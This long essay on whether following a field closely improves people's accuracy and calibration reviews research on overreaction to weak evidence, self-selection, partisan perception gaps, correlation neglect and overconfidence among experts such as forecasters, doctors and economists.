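The questions also favour optimists. The Overpopulation Project's *Can the book “Factfulness” be improved?* argues that they mislead readers by ignoring environmental problems such as the threat to biodiversity. A quiz about things that have got worse might have made the same gloomy people look well informed. One commenter who scored 13 out of 13 admitted working out from the quiz's tone that the surprisingly good answer was usually right.

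A later Gapminder project partly addresses the complaint. In 2021 Gapminder asked people in Britain, Japan and Brazil three questions about every country: how many babies were vaccinated, how many children went to primary school and how many people had electricity. People were roughly right about Western countries but underestimated the figures for the rest of the world by about half. They thought 10% of babies in Senegal had received a vaccine, when the true figure was 96%.

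The data were poor. Gapminder used only about 35 answers per question for each country, and judged that roughly 70% of the original responses were random clicks. When the truth is close to 100%, careless answers can only be too low. But the true figures for Western countries are also close to 100%, and people got those about right, so carelessness cannot explain the whole gap. All three questions concern things that have improved, so the project shows that people are badly wrong about poor countries on those subjects, but provides little evidence of how they would do on others.

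### Checking every day

Someone who follows a field closely looks at it more often than other people do. In *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), the former options trader Nassim Taleb illustrates the effect of looking often with an investment whose yearly return has an expected value of 15% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Over a shorter period, expected return shrinks in proportion to time, but volatility shrinks only in proportion to the square root of time. Over a fraction *t* of a year, the expected return is therefore 1.5√*t* times the volatility over that period. If returns follow a normal distribution, that ratio determines how often the investor sees a gain.

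| Investor checks every | Expected return | Volatility | Ratio | Chance of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 93% |
| Month | 1.25% | 2.9% | 0.43 | 67% |
| Trading day | 0.06% | 0.63% | 0.09 | 54% |

An investor who checks an excellent investment once a year sees a loss about once in fifteen years. One who checks the same investment every day sees about 135 gains and 115 losses a year. Taleb was mainly concerned with the pain of those losses, but his example also applies to beliefs, because a single day's result is almost no evidence of whether the investment is good.

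Checking daily does no harm to an investor who gives each day the little weight it deserves, because the daily checker has all the information the yearly checker has, and more. Frequent checking leads to worse beliefs only if people take small pieces of evidence too seriously, and there is good evidence that they do.

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades than diamonds and the other with more diamonds than spades. The participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. When the decks were nearly balanced, so the card provided very little information, people reacted as if it were about twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very unequal, they reacted too little. In an earlier version of the paper, the switch from overreaction to underreaction came at cards that should move a person from 50% to 64%.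 The researchers' explanation is that people usually know which direction a piece of news should move them but not how far, so they settle on a middling amount.

The same pattern appeared outside the card game. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter of a game and underreacted to one in the fourth, when it matters more. Traders of options on American shares moved prices too much months before the options expired, when the day's news was a poor guide to where the shares would end up. The excess movement disappeared in the last two weeks, when the news was much more informative.

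The card experiment produced a formula that can be applied to Taleb's investment. If *S* is the logarithm of the odds that a piece of evidence should give, people on average behave as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. Suppose an investor thinks they are equally likely to hold Taleb's investment or its mirror image, which loses as often as Taleb's gains. One good day should raise their confidence from 50% to 54%, but the formula predicts about 55.5%. One good year should raise it to 93%, but the formula predicts only 86%. The overreaction to a single day is small, but someone who checks daily can repeat it every morning, and they underreact to the yearly result, which is much stronger evidence.

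People also seem to like weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found that when participants could pay for up to three more signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A person who reads headlines every day but never opens the annual statistics makes much the same choice.

Multiplying one day's error by 250 would be wrong, because the same researchers found that people give too little weight to the number of signals they have received. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a related mistake, which is failing to see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and each of two independent signs is ten times as likely to appear if the event is coming. The first sign raises the chance to about 9%, and the second raises it to about 50%. A daily reader may therefore react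 too much to each small report and still miss what the reports show together.

For this finding, Augenblick and colleagues assume that people notice the news and know which way it points. When the direction is unclear, as it often is with news about a field, they expect people to react too little. A resignation at a ministry, for example, might mean that a policy is failing or that it is going ahead. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, also varied how informative the evidence was and found the same basic pattern. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* later presented a model in which the pattern comes from people's inattention to one feature of the evidence, though it may not hold when they neglect several.

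### Who decides to follow a field

People are more likely to follow a field if they already think it is important or about to change, which can slant followers' opinions before any of them has learned anything.

Suppose 1,000 people have heard of a new technology. Half of them think it has a 20% chance of transforming an industry within five years, and the other half think the chance is 60%. The average is 40%, and nobody has any evidence yet. If 5% of the doubters and 20% of the believers start to follow the technology closely, the followers will be 25 doubters and 100 believers. Their average estimate will be 52%, even though they have not yet learned anything from the news.

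Next, suppose some of the followers start writing about the technology, again at rates of 5% for doubters and 20% for believers. Now 16 out of every 17 writers are believers, and the writers' average estimate is about 58%. A newcomer who reads them will find what looks like a strong consensus among informed people, though most of it comes from who chose to follow the technology and who chose to write about it.

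Direct evidence on how much this matters is hard to get, because researchers would have to question people before they took up a field and then wait. Some findings on specialists fit the idea. For example, cancer researchers were more optimistic about replications in their own area than in others, though working in an area might itself cause that optimism. Other findings go against it. In the Bright Line Watch surveys, scholars of American politics were more accurate than their colleagues about the dangers to American democracy, when they should have overstated them more if people who fear for it choose to study it. Specialists in nuclear proliferation, who have good reason to think their subject urgent, raised fewer false alarms about it than other forecasters did.

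One reason may be that people can follow a danger because it would be terrible, without thinking it likely. Early believers may also be right. If the technology in the example has a 60% chance, the way followers were selected has brought their average estimate closer to the truth. Until the outcomes are known, outsiders can't tell whether the people in a field saw something coming or just wanted to see it.

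### Partisans who follow politics

In politics, many close followers also want one side to win. *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) reports a survey of 2,100 Americans by More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Members of each party said whether they agreed with seven statements, and their opponents estimated how many had agreed. The perception gap is the difference between the estimate and the actual number, and here it measures how much people exaggerated their opponents' extremism.

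On average, both sides thought that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when only about 30% did. The gap was much larger among people who paid more attention:

| Follows government and public affairs | Perception gap |
|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 8 points |
| Only now and then | 10 points |
| Some of the time | 18 points |
| Most of the time | 28 points |

The most committed groups on each side misjudged the other side by the most. Among Republicans, 85% agreed that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but the most committed progressives guessed 40%. Only 15% of Democrats agreed that most police are bad people, but the most committed conservatives guessed about 60%. The researchers divided Americans into seven groups, and the most accurate was the one they called the Politically Disengaged, which was also the least informed.

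The survey can't establish that following the news makes people wrong about their opponents. Yudkin and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, sex, ideology and partisanship, but they warn that the results are still only correlations. People who already think the worst of the other side may seek out news that confirms it. Readers of strongly partisan websites had larger gaps than other people, while viewers of the three traditional television networks had gaps 6 points smaller. More in Common also acknowledges that different statements would have produced gaps of a different size.

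Someone can also have a small gap without knowing much. The share of Republicans who agreed with the seven statements ranged from 46% to 85% and averaged 66%. A person with no idea which statements were popular could have answered 60% every time and been only 6 points too low on average, because the measure lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. That person would resemble the forecaster who always gives the base rate and has no resolution. The survey is good evidence that heavy news followers have a directional bias about their opponents, but it doesn't show that people who ignore the news understand those opponents better.

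Experiments suggest how knowledge and partisanship might combine to produce such a bias. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), asked students to read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and to judge them even-handedly. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more effort finding fault with the others. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose arguments they agreed with. These tendencies were strongest among the students who knew most about politics, perhaps because they could think of more objections. Some of this is reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief should look harder at an argument against it. But it means two informed people can read the same arguments and end up disagreeing more.

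Dan Kahan and colleagues studied what they called motivated numeracy by giving Americans a small table of figures that was easy to misread. Some people were told that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they showed crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the gun ban, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most. Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The evidence that partisans favour their own side is much stronger than the evidence that numerical ability makes them do it more.

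### Pictures that go out of date

A follower's picture of a field can also start out accurate and become wrong while they keep reading. Suppose someone learned two years ago that 20% of new cars in a country were electric. The share has since risen by 5 points every quarter, to 60%. The follower saw headlines about three of the eight rises and added 5 points for each, so they now believe the share is 35%. Someone with no interest in cars could look up the right figure in a minute, but the follower doesn't look it up because they feel they already know it.

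News selection makes an outdated picture more likely, since slow changes seldom make headlines. Our World in Data points out that death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen greatly over recent decades, which a reader of daily news could easily miss. Gapminder thinks many people's picture of the world used to be correct. For example, it says the belief that only a minority of people are within reach of modern medicine "was true 50 years ago".

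An outdated picture cannot explain all of Gapminder's results, however. When the survey asked Americans how the share of people in extreme poverty had changed over the past 20 years, only 5% knew that it had almost halved. Someone with an outdated picture would presumably say that it had stayed about the same, and 29% did. But 66% said that it had almost doubled, which had not been true at any point in that period. A steady supply of bad news is a plausible explanation for their error.

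Followers with an outdated picture of a field underestimate how much it has changed. Self-selection tends to have the opposite effect, because it fills a field with people who expect change. To predict which way followers will err, an outsider therefore has to judge which effect is stronger. Followers are more likely to underestimate change when it happens through many small, unreported steps, and more likely to expect too much when every announcement makes the news.

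### What followers still know

Followers can still know more about a field than other people do. In the 1978 study, the league members did better than the students on 80 of the 106 pairs and worse on 21. If people knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the league members knew about 54% of the pairs and the students about 43%. In the More in Common survey, the people who paid least attention to politics knew least about it, despite their small perception gap.

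A slanted picture can also preserve a lot of information. The people who put homicide almost level with stroke still had a good idea of which causes of death were common and which were rare. Their average estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale. This kind of slant damages calibration much more than resolution, so a listener who knows about it can correct for it.

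Attention can correct a misconception if the right facts reach the people paying attention. When Gapminder repeated some of its questions in Sweden, where Rosling had become famous, the share of people who knew how many children were vaccinated had risen from 8% to 27%. Of those who answered correctly, 46% said they had learned it from Rosling or Gapminder. But 27% was still below the third who would have been right by guessing.

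## Why more information can raise confidence faster than accuracy

Even if a field's news were perfectly fair, the people following it would still have to draw accurate judgements from it and know how far to trust those judgements. The argument from attention assumes that more information helps people do both. Psychologists have tested this by giving people information in stages and asking after each one what they believed and how sure they were.

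### Information in instalments

Stuart Oskamp (1965) ran one of the earliest and best-known experiments on overconfidence, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read a case study of a man called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right.

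| Latest part read | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts | 26% | 33% | – |
| Childhood | 23% | 39% | 13.2 of 25 |
| School and college | 28% | 46% | 11.4 of 25 |
| Army and later life | 28% | 53% | 8.1 of 25 |

The readers changed about half their answers after reading about Kidd's childhood, so they did use the new material. But the new answers were hardly better than the old ones, and the psychologists were not significantly more accurate than the students.

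These results come from 25 questions about one man, and the file may not have helped anyone answer them. That would explain why accuracy stayed flat, but not why confidence rose. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) later combined many studies and found that more confident clinicians did tend to be more accurate, although the relationship was weak.

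Paul Slovic and Bernard Corrigan asked eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' past performances, to choose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most want from a list of 88. The handicappers then ranked the top five horses in past races, with the names removed, using each set of facts. Collins reports in *Additional information* that they picked the winner 17% of the time with every set, while their confidence rose from 19% with five facts to over 30% with 40. They were almost perfectly calibrated with five facts but overconfident with 40.

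Slovic reported in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* that with more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. The handicappers had first chosen the facts they ranked as most useful, so it is not very surprising that the later ones added little. They could have expected this themselves.

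In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) asked people who knew a lot about American college football to predict the results of 15 games. Participants saw statistics such as yards gained and fumbles, but no team names, in five batches of six. The statistics appeared in random order to control for the effect of order. Participants picked the winner about 62% of the time, however many batches they had seen, but their confidence rose from 69% to nearly 80%.

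That increase is enough to make forecasts worse than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the football experts had stated the average confidence for every game, their score would have worsened from 0.24 to 0.27.

Tsai and colleagues also gave the statistics to a computer model. Its accuracy rose from about 56% with the first batch to 71% with all five, so the later batches did contain useful information that people couldn't combine. Tsai and colleagues concluded that people do not allow for the mental limits that stop them from using extra information well. Slovic's handicappers had the same difficulty. When they judged a race a second time, they often ranked the horses differently, and more so when they had more facts. This inconsistency may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra facts.

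In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked participants to predict professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half also learned the teams' names. Comparing separate groups avoided the problem that people who answer the same question repeatedly may feel they should sound surer each time. Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident and believed the names helped them, but they were less accurate, partly because they backed familiar teams against the statistical odds. In a version with real bets, fans who knew the names won less money.

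Extra information can make people's predictions worse when they fail to ignore what is useless, and thinking in more detail may have a similar effect. *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis by Suk and colleagues of 1.9 billion bets placed in Korea between 2008 and 2010. People who bet on the exact score of a football match were worse at predicting which team would win than people who bet only on the winner. Those who bet on scores may have been a different sort of gambler, or may have wanted bigger payouts, but Suk and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory studies that assigned people to one kind of prediction or the other.

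However, more information often does help. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) reports three experiments in which people estimated uncertain quantities and had varying control over how much information they collected first. People who collected more made better estimates. Those who collected the most tended to look for evidence against their own opinions, which may also have helped them use what they found. Someone who reads about a field mainly to find their mistakes may gain much more from it than someone who reads the same amount out of habit.

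### Football fans and stockbrokers

Laboratory experiments that give people information in instalments last an hour or so, and people who follow a field for years might learn to handle its information better. In *Forecasting the fast and frugal way*, Andersson, Ekman and Edman (2003) asked about 250 people to predict the outcome of the first round of the 2002 football World Cup before the tournament began. Participants ranged from experts, who were sports journalists, football fans and coaches, to people who knew almost nothing about football.

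In one study, experts were no more accurate than the other participants. They also overestimated how well they would do, while people with limited knowledge tended to underestimate themselves. Both groups beat chance, but following the official world rankings worked better than most participants' predictions. Giving non-experts information raised their confidence without changing their accuracy.

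One tournament is a small sample, and this one had unusually surprising results. France, the reigning champions, and Argentina, one of the favourites, both went out in the first round, which must have hurt the accuracy of people who knew how good those teams were. But the world rankings also favoured both teams, and the ranking rule still did better than most people. The experts seem to have lost accuracy by departing from that rule.

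Many of the non-experts said they had relied on which countries they recognised. They did so well partly because this was a good clue, though they didn't know it. Successful teams get more attention, so even people who ignore football are more likely to have heard of them. Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, found that Turkish students who knew very little about English football predicted English matches almost as well as English students did, by choosing teams or cities that sounded familiar. Familiarity helped these students because they had little else to go on, but it distracted the basketball fans from the half-time score, which was much better evidence.

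In *Worse Than Chance?*, Törngren and Montgomery (2004) asked stock market professionals, including portfolio managers, analysts and brokers, and laypeople (psychology students) to look at pairs of well-known stocks and pick the one in each pair that would do better over the next 30 days. The laypeople were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the professionals about 40% of the time. But the professionals were more confident, at roughly two-thirds on average, compared with just under 60% for the laypeople. When professionals said they were certain, they were right only about 12% of the time.

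Bad luck may explain why the professionals did worse than chance, because all the predictions covered the same short period. If most professionals shared one idea, such as expecting recent winners to keep winning, a single bad month for that idea would put them below chance on many pairs at once. But bad luck explains a second result less completely. Hemlin (2016) asked professionals and laypeople to predict returns and volatility on the Swedish stock exchange over three months. The professionals again did worse than both laypeople and chance at predicting returns. The two groups predicted volatility equally well, and both did better than chance.

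Following the news might not help anyone predict stock returns because traders act on it within minutes, so a stock's price already reflects most of what a diligent reader knows. An analyst may be right that one company is better than another and still not know which stock will rise faster. Volatility is more predictable because a volatile stock tends to stay volatile, and laypeople can see this as well as professionals can.

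People who know more are not always more confident. *Real knowledge is to know the extent of one's ignorance* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people with little knowledge of the stock market were more confident in their share price forecasts than people who knew more. Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* reports tests of how well a bank's traders and a group of students recognised price trends. They were underconfident when they gave probabilities and overconfident when they gave ranges. A claim that experts in some field are overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it includes how they were asked.

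### Twenty reports that share an error

Someone who follows a field closely can combine facts well and still become too confident by treating reports as independent when they aren't. Suppose someone estimates how many chips a factory makes by averaging the figures in several news reports. Each report has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 unit. Part of that error comes from an industry analyst whom all the reporters relied on, and an equally large part comes from each reporter's own mistakes. The errors of any two reports then have a correlation of 0.5.

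Averaging removes the reporters' own mistakes, because some are too high and others too low. It does nothing to the analyst's mistake, which is the same in every report. For *n* reports with correlation *r*, the typical error of the average is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With 20 reports, this is √(0.5 + 0.025), or 0.72. Someone who thinks the reports are independent sets *r* to zero and gets √(1/20), or 0.22.

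A follower who believes the typical error is 0.22 will give a 90% range that extends 1.645 times that error, or 0.37, on each side of the average. But the real typical error is 0.72, about twice that distance. If errors are normally distributed, the range contains the truth about 39% of the time.

| Reports read | Real error | Error the reader believes | How often the "90%" range is right |
|---|---|---|---|
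| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 18% |

Reading more never makes this person's estimate worse, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few reports. Twenty of these reports provide slightly less information than two independent ones, and no number of them can provide more than two would. The reader's confidence keeps growing anyway, whereas someone who stopped after one report would know less but be perfectly calibrated.

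Slanted news errs in a known direction, but the analyst here may estimate too high for one factory and too low for the next. Over many questions, the follower's errors therefore appear as overconfidence rather than directional bias. On any single question, though, everyone who read those reports will err in the same direction, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

People do make this mistake. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had participants estimate a number from several computer-generated reports, some of which partly repeated the same signal. Many participants counted the repeated signal as new each time. Most readers' errors are probably smaller than the table implies, because people also tend to make the opposite error of giving too little weight to the number of signals they have received, as Augenblick and colleagues found. A reader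 who made both errors might end up anywhere between the two error columns, with no good way of knowing where.

Five articles about a factory may quote five different people who all heard the same figure from one analyst. Readers can find this out by tracing where each article got its information, but that can take longer than reading the articles.

### Strong evidence that weighs little

Griffin and Tversky (1992) offered a more general explanation of when people become too sure in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme or striking it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). They argued that people form an impression from the strength of the evidence, then adjust too little for its weight.

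In one of their experiments, people were told that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so three heads in three spins make the odds 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Each tail cancels one head, so 18 heads in 33 spins also leave a lead of three and a probability of 77%. A perfect run looks more impressive than a narrow majority, and people were too confident after three heads in three spins and not confident enough after 18 in 33.

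People who follow a field often see vivid evidence that may not be reliable. A detailed account of a boardroom quarrel gives a strong impression of where the company is heading, even though it may come from one person with a grudge. A dull table covering 500 companies would be better evidence but would leave a weaker impression.

Griffin and Tversky expected experts to be better calibrated than laypeople when outcomes are fairly predictable, but more overconfident when outcomes are very hard to predict. They reasoned that an expert can build a rich and convincing story about what will happen, while a novice knows that they are guessing. Some older studies had already suggested this. The World Cup and stock-picking results came a decade later and fit the prediction well, but the experiment in which less knowledgeable people were more confident about share prices does not.

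### Do people who know more know how much they know?

In some fields, then, following the news does little for accuracy. The argument from attention also assumes that people who have become more accurate know better how far to trust themselves. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked whether this is true in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977).

The first experiments tested people who knew nothing useful about the task. Participants judged whether a child's drawing was by a European or an Asian artist, whether a stock would rise or fall based on its price chart, or whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting. They were right about half the time, and no more often when they were very confident than when they were barely confident. Yet they gave most of their answers a probability above 50% of being right.

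Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then let some people study labelled samples of handwriting before the test. These people got about 70% right and were much less overconfident. A few minutes of relevant learning improved both accuracy and calibration, which counts in favour of attention. But calibration was best when people got about 80% of the answers right, and on easier questions people became underconfident. Like the earlier test with psychology students, this suggests that people who know more are better calibrated mainly because their accuracy has caught up with their confidence.

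Researchers call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard–easy effect. They have argued for decades over how much of it is real, because some of it would appear even if everyone were perfectly calibrated.

Suppose five people answer a long quiz. Each has a 70% chance of getting any question right and reports 70% confidence every time. A researcher then sorts the questions by how many of the five got them right. All five will be right on about 17% of the questions by luck alone. The researcher labels these questions easy and notes that people were 100% accurate but only 70% confident. On another 16%, at most two people will be right. These questions look hard, and people seem overconfident by at least 30 points. The hard–easy effect has appeared even though all the questions were equally hard.

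Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that little of the effect remains after researchers correct for problems like this one. Another problem is the confidence scale. The lowest sensible confidence on a two-option question is 50%, so someone who is guessing and rates their confidence a bit carelessly can err only upwards. Juslin and colleagues also pointed out that quiz writers like questions with surprising answers. In studies that drew questions at random from a whole class, such as all pairs of large cities in a country, average overconfidence was close to zero.

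These are good objections to any study that sorts questions by the answers people gave. They have less force against the handwriting experiment, where the researchers made the task easier by training people and did not have to sort anything afterwards. They can't explain the instalment experiments. Oskamp's readers answered the same 25 questions each time with about the same accuracy, but their confidence rose by 20 percentage points, even though it could have fallen as low as 20%.

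The point about surprising questions also applies outside the laboratory. Someone who follows a field may be well calibrated about its ordinary events, but listeners tend to ask about disputed or unusual cases, where usually reliable signs are more likely to mislead.

### Experts who are wrong

Han and Dunning found that experts were less overconfident overall than nonexperts but at least as sure of their wrong answers. Average overconfidence can therefore hide how confident knowledgeable people are when they're wrong.

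| | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexpert | 50% | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 17.5 points |
| Expert | 75% | 85% | 70% | 81.25% | 6.25 points |

The expert is about a third as overconfident as the nonexpert, but is surer of every kind of answer, including the wrong ones. So when the expert says something false, their tone gives a listener less warning than the nonexpert's would.

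*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* also measured Murphy's resolution, used here for how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The experts' resolution was low and similar to the nonexperts'. Their extra knowledge made them right more often, but not noticeably better at telling which of their answers to doubt.

Comparing only wrong answers is a little unfair to the experts, however. Nonexperts miss many questions because they don't know the subject, and they often realize this. Experts get those questions right, so the ones they miss are more likely to be questions where reasonable thinking leads to a false answer. Even an expert with excellent self-knowledge might feel sure of those answers. The finding therefore doesn't prove that expertise makes people worse at judging what they know, but it does mean that a listener can't rely on an expert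 to sound unsure when wrong.

Related experiments are more favourable to experts. Atir and colleagues tested whether people claim knowledge they can't have, and found that real expertise protected people most against this error when they also regarded themselves as experts. They also found that experts judge more automatically whether they know something. That would save time on familiar topics, but it might also explain how experts can miss gaps in their knowledge.

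### Quizzes and forecasts

Most of the evidence that knowledgeable people are less overconfident comes from quizzes. Han and Dunning asked questions with known answers, as did Atir and colleagues and, for the most part, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The instalment experiments fall between a quiz and a forecast. The events in Kidd's life and the horse races were already over, but participants had to infer the answers from incomplete evidence instead of recalling them. In the World Cup and stock market studies, people predicted events that had not yet happened, and in these studies experts compared least favourably with other people.

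One likely reason is that chance limits how accurate many forecasts can be, while quiz answers have no such limit. Suppose a person starts out 60% confident and right 55% of the time, and years of reading raise their confidence to 80%. If their accuracy on a quiz rises to 85%, they go from 5 points overconfident to 5 points underconfident. But if they are predicting football matches, and chance keeps even the best forecasters to 65%, they end up at least 15 points overconfident.

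In both cases, the person would be right to feel they had learned a lot, but they can't tell from that feeling where the limit on their accuracy lies. Weather forecasters and bridge players can find out because they soon see how their predictions turn out, but people who follow slower fields may wait years.

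## When experience does produce calibrated judgement

Some people who follow a field closely are very well calibrated about it. US weather forecasters are the best-known example. When they gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science. It is less clear what makes them better calibrated than stockbrokers.

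### What experience needs

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this problem from opposite sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied people with impressive judgement, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army early in his career. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform, and stayed sure even after results from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

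Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that experience produces skill only under two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which observable signs have a stable relationship with what happens next. There are usually signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but very few that reliably predict a share price. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In bridge and poker, good bets often lose, but they win more often than bad ones. The second condition is a chance to learn the signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

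Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease he had predicted.

These are conditions for skill, and calibration should require less. Anyone who keeps an honest record of their guesses at coin tosses will soon learn to say 50%, even though nobody can learn to predict the tosses. Similarly, good feedback in an irregular field should teach people that their hunches are unreliable. But a run of lucky guesses can keep them from learning this. If 1,000 people pick shares by guesswork, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. Kahneman and Klein expect such people to mistake their luck for skill.

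### Forecasters, card players, doctors and economists

Researchers have measured calibration in several professions that meet the two conditions to different degrees.

| Profession | Calibration | When the result arrives | States probabilities at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Almost perfect for rain | Within a day or so | Yes |
| Expert bridge players | Almost perfect in the best-known study | Within minutes | No, but bids depend on them |
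| Doctors judging pneumonia | Right about 20% of the time when 80% sure | Soon after an X-ray, otherwise perhaps never | Seldom |
| Economic forecasters | Right 23% of the time when 53% sure on average | After months or years | Yes |

The weather figures come from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into its parts. Weather forecasters benefit from seeing many similar cases. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain twice a week, about 20 of those days should be dry each year. If it actually rained on only 60% of those days, about 40 would be dry, which would be hard to overlook. But Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting ordinary rain and temperature than hail. They call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it.

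In bridge, a pair of players commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and a few minutes later everyone at the table knows whether they did. Gideon Keren found in 1987 that expert players were almost perfectly calibrated about their chances, while amateurs did worse. Fogarty and Ross, who studied tennis players' knowledge of their own ability, cite this as evidence that expertise improves calibration.

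Keren's result may not hold for bridge players in general. A later attempt to replicate it found tournament players poorly calibrated overall, and rewarding accurate forecasts made no difference. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that competitive players also kept overestimating how well they would do in whole sessions, even though they knew how good they were compared with others, remembered their past results without bias and got accurate feedback every time. Feedback may help less when people badly want a particular result.

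The doctors did much worse. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a study of more than 1,500 diagnoses by nine physicians, who were right only about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia. But Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981) found that the doctors were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered. They seem to have had a fair idea of which patients were at greater risk, even though the probabilities they gave were far too high.

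Missing feedback may have mattered more than the slow feedback that the Behavioural Insights Team blames. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski found in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for everyone who had it. The physicians then looked for the symptoms they had seen in confirmed cases, which predicted pneumonia less well than the symptoms associated with all cases.

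Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic with a cough, and 40 of them have pneumonia. The doctors X-ray only the 100 patients with a high fever and find 20 cases. Every case they confirm involves a high fever, so they come to believe that pneumonia always comes with one, and they grow more confident of this with each year at the clinic, even though half of the people with pneumonia didn't have a high fever.

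This doesn't explain why the doctors' probabilities were so high, because most of the X-rays in this example would come back clear. The reason may be that doctors have to make decisions, and nobody scores the probabilities behind them. Missing a case of pneumonia is also much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. If a miss is *M* times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should order the X-ray once the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1/(1 + *M*), which is 10% when a miss is nine times as bad. A doctor who rightly treats 10% risks as serious every day may start to think of them as likely.

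Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians seemed to act on a threshold of this kind, but that the threshold varied widely among them. A patient therefore can't tell from a doctor's decision to order an X-ray how likely the doctor thinks pneumonia is.

### Economists who are too precise

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists in its Survey of Professional Forecasters to divide 100% among possible ranges for figures such as economic growth. The economists later learn the results. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

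Researchers call this kind of overconfidence overprecision, which means being too sure that an estimate is accurate, whether it turns out too high or too low. Campbell and Moore found little evidence that the economists leaned towards optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). They also found that more experienced forecasters were right more often but also more confident, so their extra accuracy did not make them better calibrated.

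In the same survey, the economists were better calibrated on forecasts they could check sooner. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the economists' squared errors with the uncertainty they had stated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as that uncertainty implied. If errors are normally distributed, a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time would contain it only 59% to 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought.

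The margins of error are wide, and for inflation the results are compatible with good calibration no matter how far ahead the economists were forecasting. Del Negro also found that the results depend heavily on the statistical method, especially for longer forecasts. The economists were therefore fairly clearly overconfident about growth well over a year ahead, but it is much less clear by how much.

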